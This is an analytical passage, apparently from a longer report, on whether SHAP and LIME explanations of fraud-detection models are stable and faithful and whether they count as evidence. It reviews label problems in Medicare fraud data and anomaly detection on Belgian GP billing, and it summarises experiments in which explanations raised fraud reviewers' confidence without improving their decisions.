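Some tools summarise the background data as a small number of typical records, often using a clustering method called k-means. In tests by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, this made reruns far more consistent but also changed the explanations. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random draws. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends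 background data with equal numbers of each outcome when one outcome is rare. This also changes the baseline, so the explanation compares the case with a different reference group.

A fixed random seed makes the software repeat the same draws, so a supervisor can reproduce the panel that the investigator saw. This is valuable, but it only hides the instability, because another seed might have put a different feature first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also found that KernelSHAP's seed setting did not control the choice of feature sets when the software sampled them, so an agency should check that two runs match.

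Averaging several runs is a sound way to reduce random variation, as long as the model is the same. Averaging over retrained models is riskier. In the example where distance replaced volume, the two explanations average 20 for volume, 30 for top codes and 20 for distance, so top codes rank first even though they rank first in neither explanation. The average is correct only if the agency also averages the two models' scores, because it then describes the combined model.

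Features that always occur together are better treated as one. If the calculation switches A and C on and off as a pair, the pair gets 40 points and B gets 30 under either model, because the software then scores only combinations that real providers have. The panel no longer shows whether the model uses A or C, but the investigator learns that both are worth checking. Conditional SHAP values would also be the same for both models, but they would give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

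The remaining option is to show the uncertainty, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues suggest doing by running SHAP several times and reporting the range of each feature's value and rank. For the German loan applicant, the SHAP value of savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 and its rank from first to fourth, so a reader would have reason not to rely on the order. But the range covers only what the analyst varied. For TreeSHAP with a fixed background, the range around A's 40 points would be zero, even if the next version of the model gave those points to C.

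## Whether a reason for a score is evidence of fraud

Suppose the panel for the invented catheter supplier is both faithful and stable. Rapid growth in claims really did add 0.34 to its score of 0.74, and the software gives the same answer every time. To get from there to a finding of fraud, an investigator has to establish four things:

| Claim | How it could fail for this supplier |
| --- | --- |
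| Growth raised the score | The attribution misdescribes the model |
| A high score means that the supplier resembles providers labeled as fraudulent, or is statistically rare | The model learned something else, such as how to recognise particular providers |
| The label, or the rarity, goes with misconduct | The labels are wrong, or the supplier grew because a competitor closed |
| The misconduct was deliberate | A clerk used the wrong billing code |

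SHAP and LIME bear only on the first of the four claims, and doubts about the others compound. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, all four would be true only 41 percent of the time.

### Labels from the list of excluded providers

Researchers who train fraud models on public Medicare data often take their labels from the List of Excluded Individuals and Entities (LEIE), which covers people and companies barred from billing Medicare. The health department's inspector general updates the list monthly.

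In *Explainable machine learning models for Medicare fraud detection*, Hancock, Bauder and colleagues (2023) used the LEIE to label billing records as fraudulent or honest. They started with billing summaries for 2013 to 2019, with one record per provider per year, and looked up each provider's identification number in the LEIE. If a provider was listed for a type of exclusion that they count as fraud, they labeled all of its records from before the end of the exclusion as fraudulent. They labeled every other record as honest.

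This rule labels providers rather than claims. Suppose a doctor bills honestly from 2013 to 2017, starts billing for invented visits in 2018 and is added to the list in 2019. The rule labels all seven years as fraud, so the model is trained on five honest years as if they were fraudulent.

The opposite error, labeling fraudulent records as honest, is probably far more common. In the data on doctors' services, only 3,954 of 8,669,497 records (0.046 percent) are labeled as fraud. If the true share were 1 percent, about 86,700 records would be fraudulent, and more than 95 percent of them would be labeled honest. Training would then push the model to give most fraud a low score. Providers also drop off the exclusion list when their exclusion ends, so Hancock and colleagues recommend using archived copies to label older records.

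GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Congress that incorrect labels in historical data could lead to false results. Thomas (2026) warned in *Data Quality and a Skilled Workforce Are Essential* that if there are too many false results, agencies could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than they save by using it.

An entry on the list doesn't always mean billing fraud. *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs* sorts the grounds for excluding doctors into fraud, unlawful prescribing of controlled substances, and convictions for health crimes. Hancock and colleagues use only some types of exclusion, but *Impact of the composition of feature extraction and class sampling* (2022) describes a rule for prescription data that counts any provider on the list as fraudulent. If a model learns from such labels, attributing a large share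 of a score to opioid prescriptions might mean only that the doctor resembles others excluded for unlawful prescribing. An investigator looking for false bills would then be checking the wrong thing. However, Wiederstein points out in *The LEIE Database* that leaving out exclusions that don't indicate fraud makes the positive examples even scarcer.

Enforcement also affects who gets caught. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, examined Justice Department press releases that named hospitals in fraud cases. Florida, Pennsylvania and New York accounted for more than a third of the department's hospital fraud litigation. Of 449 press releases, 55 percent contained the word "whistleblower" and 3 percent the word "data". A model trained on these cases would partly learn where employees come forward and where prosecutors have time. If the provider's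 state were a feature, a faithful attribution could give "Florida" a positive share of the score because of these enforcement patterns alone.

A model can even match its labels without learning anything about fraud. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar (2023), in *Data-Centric AI for Healthcare Fraud Detection*, built nine data sets with LEIE labels and kept personal identifiers out of the features. Large models could still identify individual providers from their detailed billing profiles. If a doctor's 2015 record is in the training data and the 2016 record is in the test data, such a model can reuse the label it memorised, which inflates its test results. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar propose keeping all of a provider's records on the same side of the train-test split. Without that precaution, average charges might rank high in an attribution only because they help the model identify a doctor from the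 training data.

The features in these data sets also limit how useful an attribution can be. For doctors' services, Hancock and colleagues drop the procedure codes and keep statistics such as the mean and standard deviation of a provider's charges. An attribution could therefore show that a doctor's charges vary unusually widely, but not which service to investigate.

### The public provider-fraud data set

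Another popular source of labels is a data set on Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to build models. According to NYC Data Science's *Utilizing Data to Predict and Characterize Healthcare Fraud*, it contains more than 40,000 inpatient records, more than 500,000 outpatient records, details of more than 130,000 patients, and a fraud flag for each provider. Rasel, Razib and Zadid appear to have used the same data set when they reported stable SHAP rankings.

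About 9 percent of the providers have a flag for "possible fraud", roughly 200 times the share of fraudulent records in the LEIE-based data on doctors' services. It is unclear who set these flags or on what grounds. NYC Data Science's *Identifying Provider Fraud For Healthcare Insurers*, which describes very similar files, says that the flag applies to a provider rather than a claim and that the claims are mostly from 2009. Sneha's university project *Healthcare Provider Fraud Detection Analysis by applying supervised machine learning models*, which has the same name as the Kaggle data set, describes its data as synthetic.

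Models trained on data of this kind can reach very high scores. *Enhancing Medicare Fraud Detection* (2025) combines neural networks and gradient boosting with SHAP explanations, and reports a ranking score (AUC) of 0.97 out of 1 on test data. Farahmandazad, Danesh and Fazel Najaf Abadi (2025), in *Application of Standard Machine Learning Models for Medicare Fraud Detection*, report 98.8 percent accuracy on validation data. These figures measure agreement with the flag. If someone set the flag by looking for high billing totals, a good model would learn to do the same, and SHAP would correctly rank billing totals first, but this would not show whether high totals indicate fraud.

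In *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, Ebinezer and Krishna (2026) generated 4,000 artificial claims with 83 features each and labeled about 18 percent of them as fraudulent using their own scoring rule. The rule was based on signs such as a claim-to-premium ratio above 1.8, repeated provider identifiers and unusual pairs of diagnosis and procedure. They then trained models on these labels and used SHAP to find the factors related to fraud.

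The SHAP values can't reveal anything about how real fraud looks. At best, they recover the rule that Ebinezer and Krishna wrote.

### Rarity in place of labels

Anomaly detection avoids the problem of biased labels, but it assumes that unusual billing is associated with misconduct. Labels can also conceal this assumption. In *Impact of Class Imbalance on Unsupervised Label Generation for Medicare Fraud Detection*, Kennedy and Khoshgoftaar use an unsupervised method to create the fraud labels. An attribution for a model trained on such labels would appear to explain known fraud, although the labels came from statistical patterns in the data.

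Shekhar and colleagues make a stronger case for rarity by tying it to money. They ranked 2,207 hospitals using Medicare claims from 2017, without any fraud labels. One of their detectors compares each hospital's mix of billing codes with that of similar hospitals and calculates

excess spending per stay = Σ cost of code × (hospital's share of stays − peers' share of stays)

where the sum runs over all billing codes. Suppose a hospital bills 30 percent of its stays under a $20,000 code and the rest under a $10,000 code, while its peers use the expensive code for 20 percent. The excess is $20,000 × 0.1 − $10,000 × 0.1, or $1,000 per stay. A hospital that is unusual in ways that don't raise its payments gets no excess, so the score is closer to a motive for fraud than a general measure of rarity would be.

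Of the top 50 hospitals in the combined ranking from all the detectors, 21 had appeared in Justice Department press releases about fraud, compared with about four expected by chance. The codes that contributed most to suspicion tended to be ambiguous and well paid rather than codes for rare diseases, which fits manipulation better than specialist care.

This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for the reasons. The press releases could come from any year and concern any type of fraud. A hospital that had paid kickbacks for referrals would count as a success even if the explanation concerned its diagnosis codes. The result also varied with the sample. When Shekhar and colleagues used only claims that began in an emergency room, the top 50 contained just 1.4 times as many hospitals named in press releases as expected by chance. Some of the 29 top-ranked hospitals without a press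 release may have committed fraud that nobody has found, and others may be honest.

### The Belgian general practitioners

The most detailed account of healthcare investigators using SHAP comes from the Christian Health Insurance Fund, Belgium's largest health insurer, with more than 4.5 million members. In *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data*, De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues (2025) used anomaly detection to help the fund's experts find doctors with unusual billing. They chose this method because labels are expensive to produce and cover only known kinds of fraud and waste.

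The researchers used nearly 12.9 million medical acts by 11,851 general practitioners. They worked with the insurer's experts to narrow hundreds of features to 66, such as the type of act, the place and the amount billed. They summarised each doctor's acts in a single record. The insurer also supplied a list of 38 doctors already known for excessive use of certain billing codes, to test whether the methods could find them.

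Most features were categories, and one had 159,155 possible values. Giving every value its own column produced 191,707 columns. De Meulemeester and colleagues instead replaced each value with three numbers, called an embedding, chosen so that values with similar patterns of use got similar numbers. This reduced the table to 234 columns.

They tried 15 detection methods on both versions of the data. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen doctor from the list of 38 would rank above a randomly chosen doctor not on it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are five of the results:

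| Method | One column per value | Embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| K nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| LUNAR (a neural network that compares neighbours) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| LODA (a set of simple histograms) | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The embeddings helped every method, but even the best results are modest. At an AUC of 0.82, an average of 18 percent of the other 11,813 doctors, or about 2,100, ranked above each of the 38 doctors on the list. Some of these higher-ranked doctors may have been anomalies that the experts didn't know about. An insurer that could interview only 100 doctors would miss many of the 38 unless most of them ranked near the top.

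De Meulemeester and colleagues computed SHAP values for the highest-ranked doctors from each model and added up the values of all columns derived from the same original feature. To avoid showing a separate panel for every model, they rescaled the SHAP values and averaged them over all the models. The experts saw this average next to ordinary statistics comparing the doctor with other general practitioners. Doctors who appeared in the top group of more models were higher on the experts' list.

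One doctor near the top had high SHAP values for discipline, location, subcategory of treatment and total amount billed. The underlying statistics showed that the doctor, a general practitioner, billed far more than most others in that discipline, mainly for orthopaedic surgery in general hospitals, with billing codes that included knee and hip replacements. The experts concluded that the doctor mostly assisted surgeons. The algorithm also identified several others with the same pattern, a trend the insurer's experts hadn't known about.

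De Meulemeester and colleagues state that this behaviour "by itself does not indicate fraud or waste". Every SHAP value may have been correct, and the doctor was unusual for a general practitioner, but general practitioners were the wrong comparison group for someone who worked in operating theatres. The study was a proof of concept on pseudonymised data, and the researchers did not re-identify anyone, so it doesn't establish whether any of these doctors billed improperly.

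The researchers argue that SHAP made the result interpretable, since an investigator could use the SHAP values with simple statistics and charts to see at once what was anomalous. This is plausible, because SHAP reduced 66 features to four worth looking at. But the plain statistics and billing codes showed what the doctor did. The study describes one success and doesn't compare the experts with others who had only the statistics, so it is hard to say how much SHAP added.

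### What an average over models explains

As with retrained models, an average of SHAP values correctly explains only the average of the models' scores. The Belgian list instead depended on how many models had a doctor in their top group, so the average can misstate why the doctor is on it. Suppose there are three models, and the rescaling makes each model's shares add up to 1:

| Model | Doctor in its top group? | Location | Amount billed |
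| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | No | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The amount billed leads the average, although location was the main reason in both models that put the doctor on the list.

De Meulemeester and colleagues acknowledge that methods may flag the same doctor for different reasons, and that seeing the separate explanations is useful. But fifteen panels per doctor would be too many to read. A reasonable compromise would be to average only over the models that flagged the doctor, and to show how many of them had each feature among their main reasons. The investigator could then see whether a reason was common to many models or came from a single extreme one.

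### Knowledge and intent

Even an accurate finding of improper billing does not by itself establish fraud. The civil False Claims Act covers people who knowingly present a false claim, and the Anti-Kickback Statute covers those who "knowingly and willfully" offer or accept payment for referrals, as GAO explains.

Billing patterns can help establish intent once someone has compared a hospital's bills with its medical records. Honest mistakes should sometimes cost the hospital money, so a long run of errors that all raise its payments is suspicious. But the attribution can't provide this evidence, because the model uses only the codes the hospital chose.

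The facts that decide prosecuted cases are often not in the claims. GAO describes a Texas doctor who signed thousands of medical records and orders for braces and genetic tests and falsely stated that he had diagnosed the patients. A model might well have flagged the volume of orders, but someone had to find out whether he had diagnosed the patients to know that his statements were false.

### The same kind of panel for right and wrong flags

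Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 providers are fraudulent. A model flags 600 of them, along with 2 percent of the other 99,000, which is 1,980. Only 23 percent of the 2,580 flagged providers are fraudulent.

The flag itself is evidence of fraud. Fraudulent providers are 30 times as likely as honest ones to be flagged (60 percent against 2 percent), so a flag raises the odds of fraud from 1 to 99 to 30 to 99. But the software will produce a list of reasons for all 2,580 flagged providers, and 1,980 of them are honest. The SHAP values for honest providers will add up just as exactly as those for fraudulent ones, and their top features may look just as suspicious.

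The share of right flags also depends heavily on how common fraud is. GAO has been looking into whether it is even feasible to estimate the amount of fraud in Medicare. With the same detection rates, the results would be:

| Fraudulent providers per 100,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 120 | 1,996 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,980 | 23% |
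| 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 61% |

If the model and the background data are the same, a provider's SHAP values will be identical in all three cases. The panel therefore can't show the investigator whether the chance of fraud is 6 percent or 61 percent.

Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. An investigator might treat a high score as one ground for suspicion and rapid growth as another, but the model already used the growth to calculate the score. The reasons may also overlap with each other. If claims and patient numbers always rise together, SHAP might list both with a share of 0.17, although the second adds no new information. All five reasons on a list can reflect the same fact, that the provider is growing.

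Reading the reasons for a score can still change the estimated probability of fraud if the investigator knows something that isn't in the model's data, such as that the only other clinic in town has just closed.

### Using an attribution to decide what to check

Defenders of these tools can accept all of this and reply that an attribution can help an investigator decide which records to request without being evidence itself. Shekhar and colleagues write that their explanations can't provide evidence of fraud to a legal standard but can be starting points for audits or claim reviews. GAO likewise reports that Medicare's models should guide investigators in collecting evidence.

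Suppose that all 2,580 flags in the base-rate example concern equipment suppliers, that growth in deliveries is the main reason for the flags, and that investigators respond by calling patients. Suppose also, using invented figures, that patients report missing deliveries for 90 percent of the fraudulent suppliers and 5 percent of the honest ones. Then 540 fraudulent suppliers and 99 honest ones fail the check, so the chance of fraud among them is about 85 percent, up from 23 percent before the calls. The evidence comes from the calls, which the attribution helped investigators decide to make.

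The benefit depends on choosing a check that could clear the supplier. An investigator who only confirms that claims grew by 900 percent has verified an input to the model. Except where there are data errors, that input is correct for honest suppliers too, so the chance of fraud stays at about 23 percent. Asking whether the equipment arrived is a better check because the answer will usually differ between honest and fraudulent suppliers.

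*Collaborative artificial intelligence system for investigation of healthcare claims compliance* describes a system that extracts rules from healthcare policy documents, applies them to claims and explains why a particular claim doesn't comply. This gives an investigator a more direct lead than a SHAP value for growth, which doesn't identify any claim as false. The investigator can compare the claim with the rule, although a violation doesn't establish intent.

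Attributions can also draw investigators' attention away from fraud that the model doesn't measure. If a supplier pays doctors for referrals, the deliveries may be genuine and every patient may confirm them. The payments won't appear in the claims, so no feature will represent them directly. An investigator who closes the case after checking only the top three reasons would miss the scheme, even if the attribution described the model perfectly.

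## Whether explanations improve fraud reviewers' decisions

If an attribution helps investigators choose what to check, they should make more correct decisions, make fewer costly mistakes or spend less time per case. An explanation is useful in this sense if reviewers do measurably better with it than with the case data and risk score alone.

The comparison with the score alone matters because the score may account for most of the improvement. For example, reviewers might decide 70 percent of cases correctly from the data alone, 80 percent when they also see the score, and 80 percent when they see the score and a SHAP panel. Comparing only the first and last groups would make the ten-point gain look like an effect of the SHAP panel, although the panel added nothing.

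*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) identifies a flaw in the design of a well-known medical study led by Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own, but nobody saw the predictions without the explanations. The study is therefore evidence that the whole system helped, but it can't show how much SHAP contributed.

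Reviewers' opinions of explanations don't show whether the explanations improve their decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions*, five audit and compliance professionals each rated SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5. They may have been right to like the explanations, but the rating doesn't show whether they would have decided any of the 20 cases differently.

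### Three analysts and a half-fraud sample

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran one of the few experiments in which professionals reviewed real cases and one condition showed the model's score without an explanation. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. An online retailer used a type of random forest to score its orders for fraud, and analysts reviewed those the model was unsure about. Three of these analysts decided whether to accept or decline 1,300 past orders whose true outcome the researchers knew.

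The experiment had three stages. For the first 200 orders, the analysts saw only the order and the customer's history. For the next 200, they also saw the score. In the last stage they saw the score and an explanation, with 300 orders each for LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is software for the older Saabas method. Every explanation listed six features in plain language, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and in green if they lowered it. The researchers picked the orders so that half were fraudulent, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

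| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Share of legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

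The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but left them barely more accurate than chance. With SHAP explanations, they regained almost nine of the 11 points of accuracy they had lost.

That recovery is the most favourable result for explanations in either experiment with these analysts, but it was not statistically significant. It could still be real, because Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points and could easily have missed a true gain of nine points.

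The analysts were also given some of the same orders, about one in eight, to measure how often they agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 with data only, −0.02 with the model's score, 0.15 with SHAP and 0.53 with LIME. Analysts may have agreed more with LIME because they kept seeing the same reason. Its explanations drew on only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90 percent of them.

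### Counting the cost of each mistake

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, repeated it in 2022 with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They thought the first version had differed too much from the analysts' real job. This time 15 percent of the orders were fraudulent, as in the retailer's review queue, and the analysts could escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they normally do. Each condition had 500 orders, and no analyst saw an order they had already reviewed.

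The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, which they call Percent Dollar Regret. It is the percentage of the possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. The calculation gives each decision a value, as a multiple of the price of the order:

| | Legitimate order | Fraudulent order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | +4 | −3 |
| Decline | +3.2 | 0 |

A good sale is worth 4 because the merchant gets the price of the order now and expects three times as much from the same customer later. Declining a legitimate order loses only 0.8 of its price on average. The researchers assume that half of these customers pay with another card and that only one in ten takes future business elsewhere, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, which covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting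 more fraud. The formula is then

Percent Dollar Regret = 100 × (0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

For 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, the possible revenue is $34,000. An analyst who approved every order would lose $4,500 of it, a regret of 13.2 percent. Because fraud is rare, that analyst would catch none of it and still have an accuracy of 85 percent, higher than the real analysts achieved under any condition.

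The measure counts an escalated order as correctly decided, because the senior analyst usually gets it right, but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

### Real and placebo explanations

An explanation might help just by making people slow down and think. To test this, Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebos that looked like the real explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's inputs, and the other listed facts that obviously have no bearing on fraud, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. If reviewers do as well with these as with SHAP, any benefit from the SHAP explanation doesn't come from its content.

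| What the analysts saw | Percent Dollar Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Share of legitimate orders declined | Escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
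| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score cut almost 28 seconds from the average decision and raised accuracy by more than five points, and both changes were statistically significant. Regret hardly changed, because the analysts caught no more fraud than before. They only declined fewer legitimate orders, and wrongly declining an order costs this merchant little.

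None of the three explanation methods improved decisions compared with the score alone. Regret was slightly higher with each of them, though not significantly, and decisions took significantly longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Random features did about as well as the real explanations. The choice of measure matters because accuracy ignores how much each mistake costs. LIME had the highest accuracy in the experiment but also the worst regret.

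Much of the variation in time comes from the ten-minute penalty. Without it, by a rough calculation from the published rates, analysts spent about 44 seconds on an order with data only, 38 with the score, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the placebos took less time than TreeSHAP because they came last, when the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. But the analysts spent about as long on an order with random features as with TreeSHAP before the penalty was added, which suggests that the total time was lower because they escalated fewer orders.

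Explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure of 24 percent of decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with TreeSHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. With the placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information as much worse, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a nonsensical one. But this had no visible effect on their decisions, since they didn't escalate fewer orders when they felt surer or more orders when the explanation was nonsense.

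In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they gave up on explanations that didn't make sense, which made the work faster. Another read each explanation carefully and checked it against the order, which may account for some of the extra seconds. The analysts wanted explanations that were easy to verify elsewhere in the data, a record of how accurate past explanations had been, and all the important information visible in one window without scrolling.

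### Why the two experiments disagree

The first experiment suggested that the score makes decisions worse and that explanations partly offset this effect. In the second, the score improved decisions and explanations added nothing. The researchers changed several things between the experiments, so it is not certain which change caused the different results, though the published figures allow a partial answer.

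The fraud rate explains much of the result. These analysts approved most orders, which is sensible when 15 percent are fraudulent but a very poor choice when half are. The table below shows what the results would have been if only 15 percent of orders had been fraudulent and the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate orders as in the first experiment. The regret column also assumes that all orders have the same price.

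| 2021 condition | Accuracy at 50% fraud, as reported | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Percent Dollar Regret at 15% fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8 |
| LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7 |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4 |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5 |

The data-only condition drops from first place to fourth in accuracy and is level with SHAP and LIME in regret, even though the analysts' decisions are the same. The first experiment's main result, that analysts decide best without any help from the model, therefore depends on an artificial fraud rate.

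The score alone still ranks last, with a regret slightly worse than that of approving everything. With the score, the analysts caught about twice as large a share of the fraud in the second experiment as in the first, and declined far fewer legitimate orders. The score-only condition in the first experiment contained only 200 orders, and the three analysts agreed no more often than chance would predict, so it may have been a bad sample. If so, the score alone hurt decisions less than it seemed, which left less for the explanations to correct. The queue also had more than three times the usual amount of fraud, which Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest may have confused the analysts.

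The second experiment deserves more weight because its cases and options were closer to the real job and its samples were larger. Its regret result also held when the researchers recalculated it with many other cost values, including penalties for missed fraud from one to six times the order's price. They never found a significant difference between conditions.

### What the 2022 result can support

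The three participants were all the analysts the company had for this work, but they can't represent fraud analysts in general, let alone healthcare investigators. If one of them read explanations in an unusual way, that could shift the averages, although the main results held when the researchers adjusted for differences between the analysts.

Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of each condition is hard to separate from practice and fatigue. Practice could explain part of the speed-up when the score appeared. It can't easily explain the slowdown that followed, since people usually get faster as they go on, which makes that finding more convincing. Practice alone also doesn't explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again for the placebos at the end.

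The lack of a significant gain is weaker evidence than it sounds about catching fraud, the outcome that matters most to an investigator, because 500 orders at a 15 percent fraud rate contain only about 75 fraudulent ones. Reviewers caught 49 percent of fraud with the score alone and 38 percent with TreeSHAP, a difference of about eight orders that could be due to chance. Chance could equally have hidden a modest benefit. The experiment does rule out a large improvement, and every real explanation method did worse than the score alone.

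The analysts spent only a short time with each explanation and never learned which of their decisions were wrong. In their normal work they get regular feedback, so they might learn to use explanations better over months. The cases also had scores in the middle of the model's range, so the explanations gave little clear evidence for or against fraud. Explanations of very high scores could be more helpful.

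The card experiments differ from healthcare investigations most in the task itself. An analyst reviews a card order in about a minute, with everything needed on the screen, while a provider investigation can last for months and involve interviews, site visits and medical records. Ten seconds spent reading an explanation would slow a one-minute review noticeably but make little difference to a long investigation, where the explanation could save days if it helped the investigator choose the right records to check first. The card experiments couldn't test for that benefit, because analysts had no further records to request except by escalating.

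### A simpler test and a larger follow-up

An earlier experiment suggested the same thing. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) gave 159 people, most of them students, a simplified version of alert review. In the first part, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly classified people as earning over $50,000. They judged ten cases using the data and the model's confidence score, then saw each case again with SHAP values and could change their answer.

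Accuracy was 59 percent before participants saw the SHAP values and 61 percent after. Unlike the card-fraud researchers, Weerts and colleagues tested whether the two figures were equivalent, with a limit of five percentage points, and found that they were. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because it shows that any benefit was small and not just hidden by a lack of data. Mental effort, which participants rated on a nine-point scale, was also practically unchanged, at 4.7 without SHAP and 4.8 with it.

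The second part used a harder task, with 13 features instead of five. Fifty-seven people judged whether a model had correctly predicted students' results in mathematics, and wrote down their reasons. Again SHAP made no significant difference to accuracy, but it changed what people paid attention to. For one student, two of the 20 participants who saw no SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. The same happened in five of the 14 cases. Weerts and colleagues found no case where people stopped considering a feature because SHAP gave it little weight.

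This result is mildly encouraging for investigators because SHAP can draw their attention to facts they would otherwise overlook. Those facts didn't lead to better answers in these tasks, perhaps because participants couldn't investigate them further.

The largest recent test is the user experiment in the 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which compared eight definitions of an absent feature. Researchers from Feedzai also took part in this study. The experiment involved 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews on subjects that included card fraud, credit and maternal health. Each participant saw cases with different versions of the Shapley values and cases with none, in random order, which removes the problem of fixed stages. The screen always showed the score, and the explanation was a bar chart of the top four features with a short sentence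 about each.

No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Compared with seeing no explanation, the odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 for the standard interventional values to 1.19 for a variant that draws every absent feature separately, where 1 means no change. For a reviewer who is right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, those ratios would mean being right 70 and 78 percent of the time, but neither ratio differs significantly from 1. The size of the error in the model's score mattered much more than the presence or type of explanation.

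The slowdown from 2022 mostly did not recur. Compared with no explanation, median review time was 16 percent longer when the explanation used a baseline of all zeros, 11 percent longer with one other version, and within about 6 percent with the remaining six. Confidence did rise again. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with conditional values as with no explanation, and about 1.5 times as high with two other versions. Greater confidence with unchanged accuracy is now the best-supported finding in this line of research.

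Some companies may want to give explanations to a language model instead of a human reviewer. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested an AI agent as the reviewer of uncertain cases in a system that also included TreeSHAP explanations. On simulated payments, the agent was right in 65.0 percent of cases, compared with 71.7 percent for a threshold on the classifier's score. The classifier was correct in most of the cases where the two disagreed, and the agent gave a coherent reason for each of its errors. Sharma did not compare the agent with and without TreeSHAP, so the result does not show whether explanations affected its decisions.

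### Evidence from health insurance

The closest thing to a controlled trial on healthcare claims is a master's thesis, *Enhancing Fraud Detection in the Insurance Industry* (Costa, 2023). Costa worked at Future Healthcare Group, a Portuguese company that manages health insurance. The company already used an isolation forest to flag unusual claims, and a person had to review each flagged claim before any decision. Costa added SHAP explanations, having dropped LIME early because it gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same claims.

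Over eight weeks in 2023, one audit specialist reviewed 234 flagged claims. Costa randomly chose 115 to include an explanation, and the other 119 included only the model's classification.

| | With SHAP | Without SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per claim | 1 min 17 s | 1 min 24 s |
| Share of flags the specialist confirmed | 51% | 48% |

The seven-second saving just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the difference in confirmed flags was well within chance. The saving comes to about 13 minutes over all 115 claims. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of the slowdown among the card-fraud analysts. The specialist did the timing and knew which claims had explanations, so expectations could have influenced the result.

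Costa measures the model's precision as the share of flags that the specialist confirmed, so the specialist's own verdict is the study's only standard of truth. If explanations led to more confirmations, the specialist might have spotted more real problems or might have been persuaded by the model's reasons. The data can't distinguish the two, which would have required an independent auditor to review the same claims without seeing the explanations.

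The specialist rated 88 percent of the explanations as useful. The verdict on the claim seems to have influenced these ratings, because the specialist rated 22 percent of the explanations for false alarms as useless and none of the others. An explanation of a false alarm can be very useful if it quickly shows why the model was wrong, so the ratings may partly measure whether the specialist agreed with the flag.

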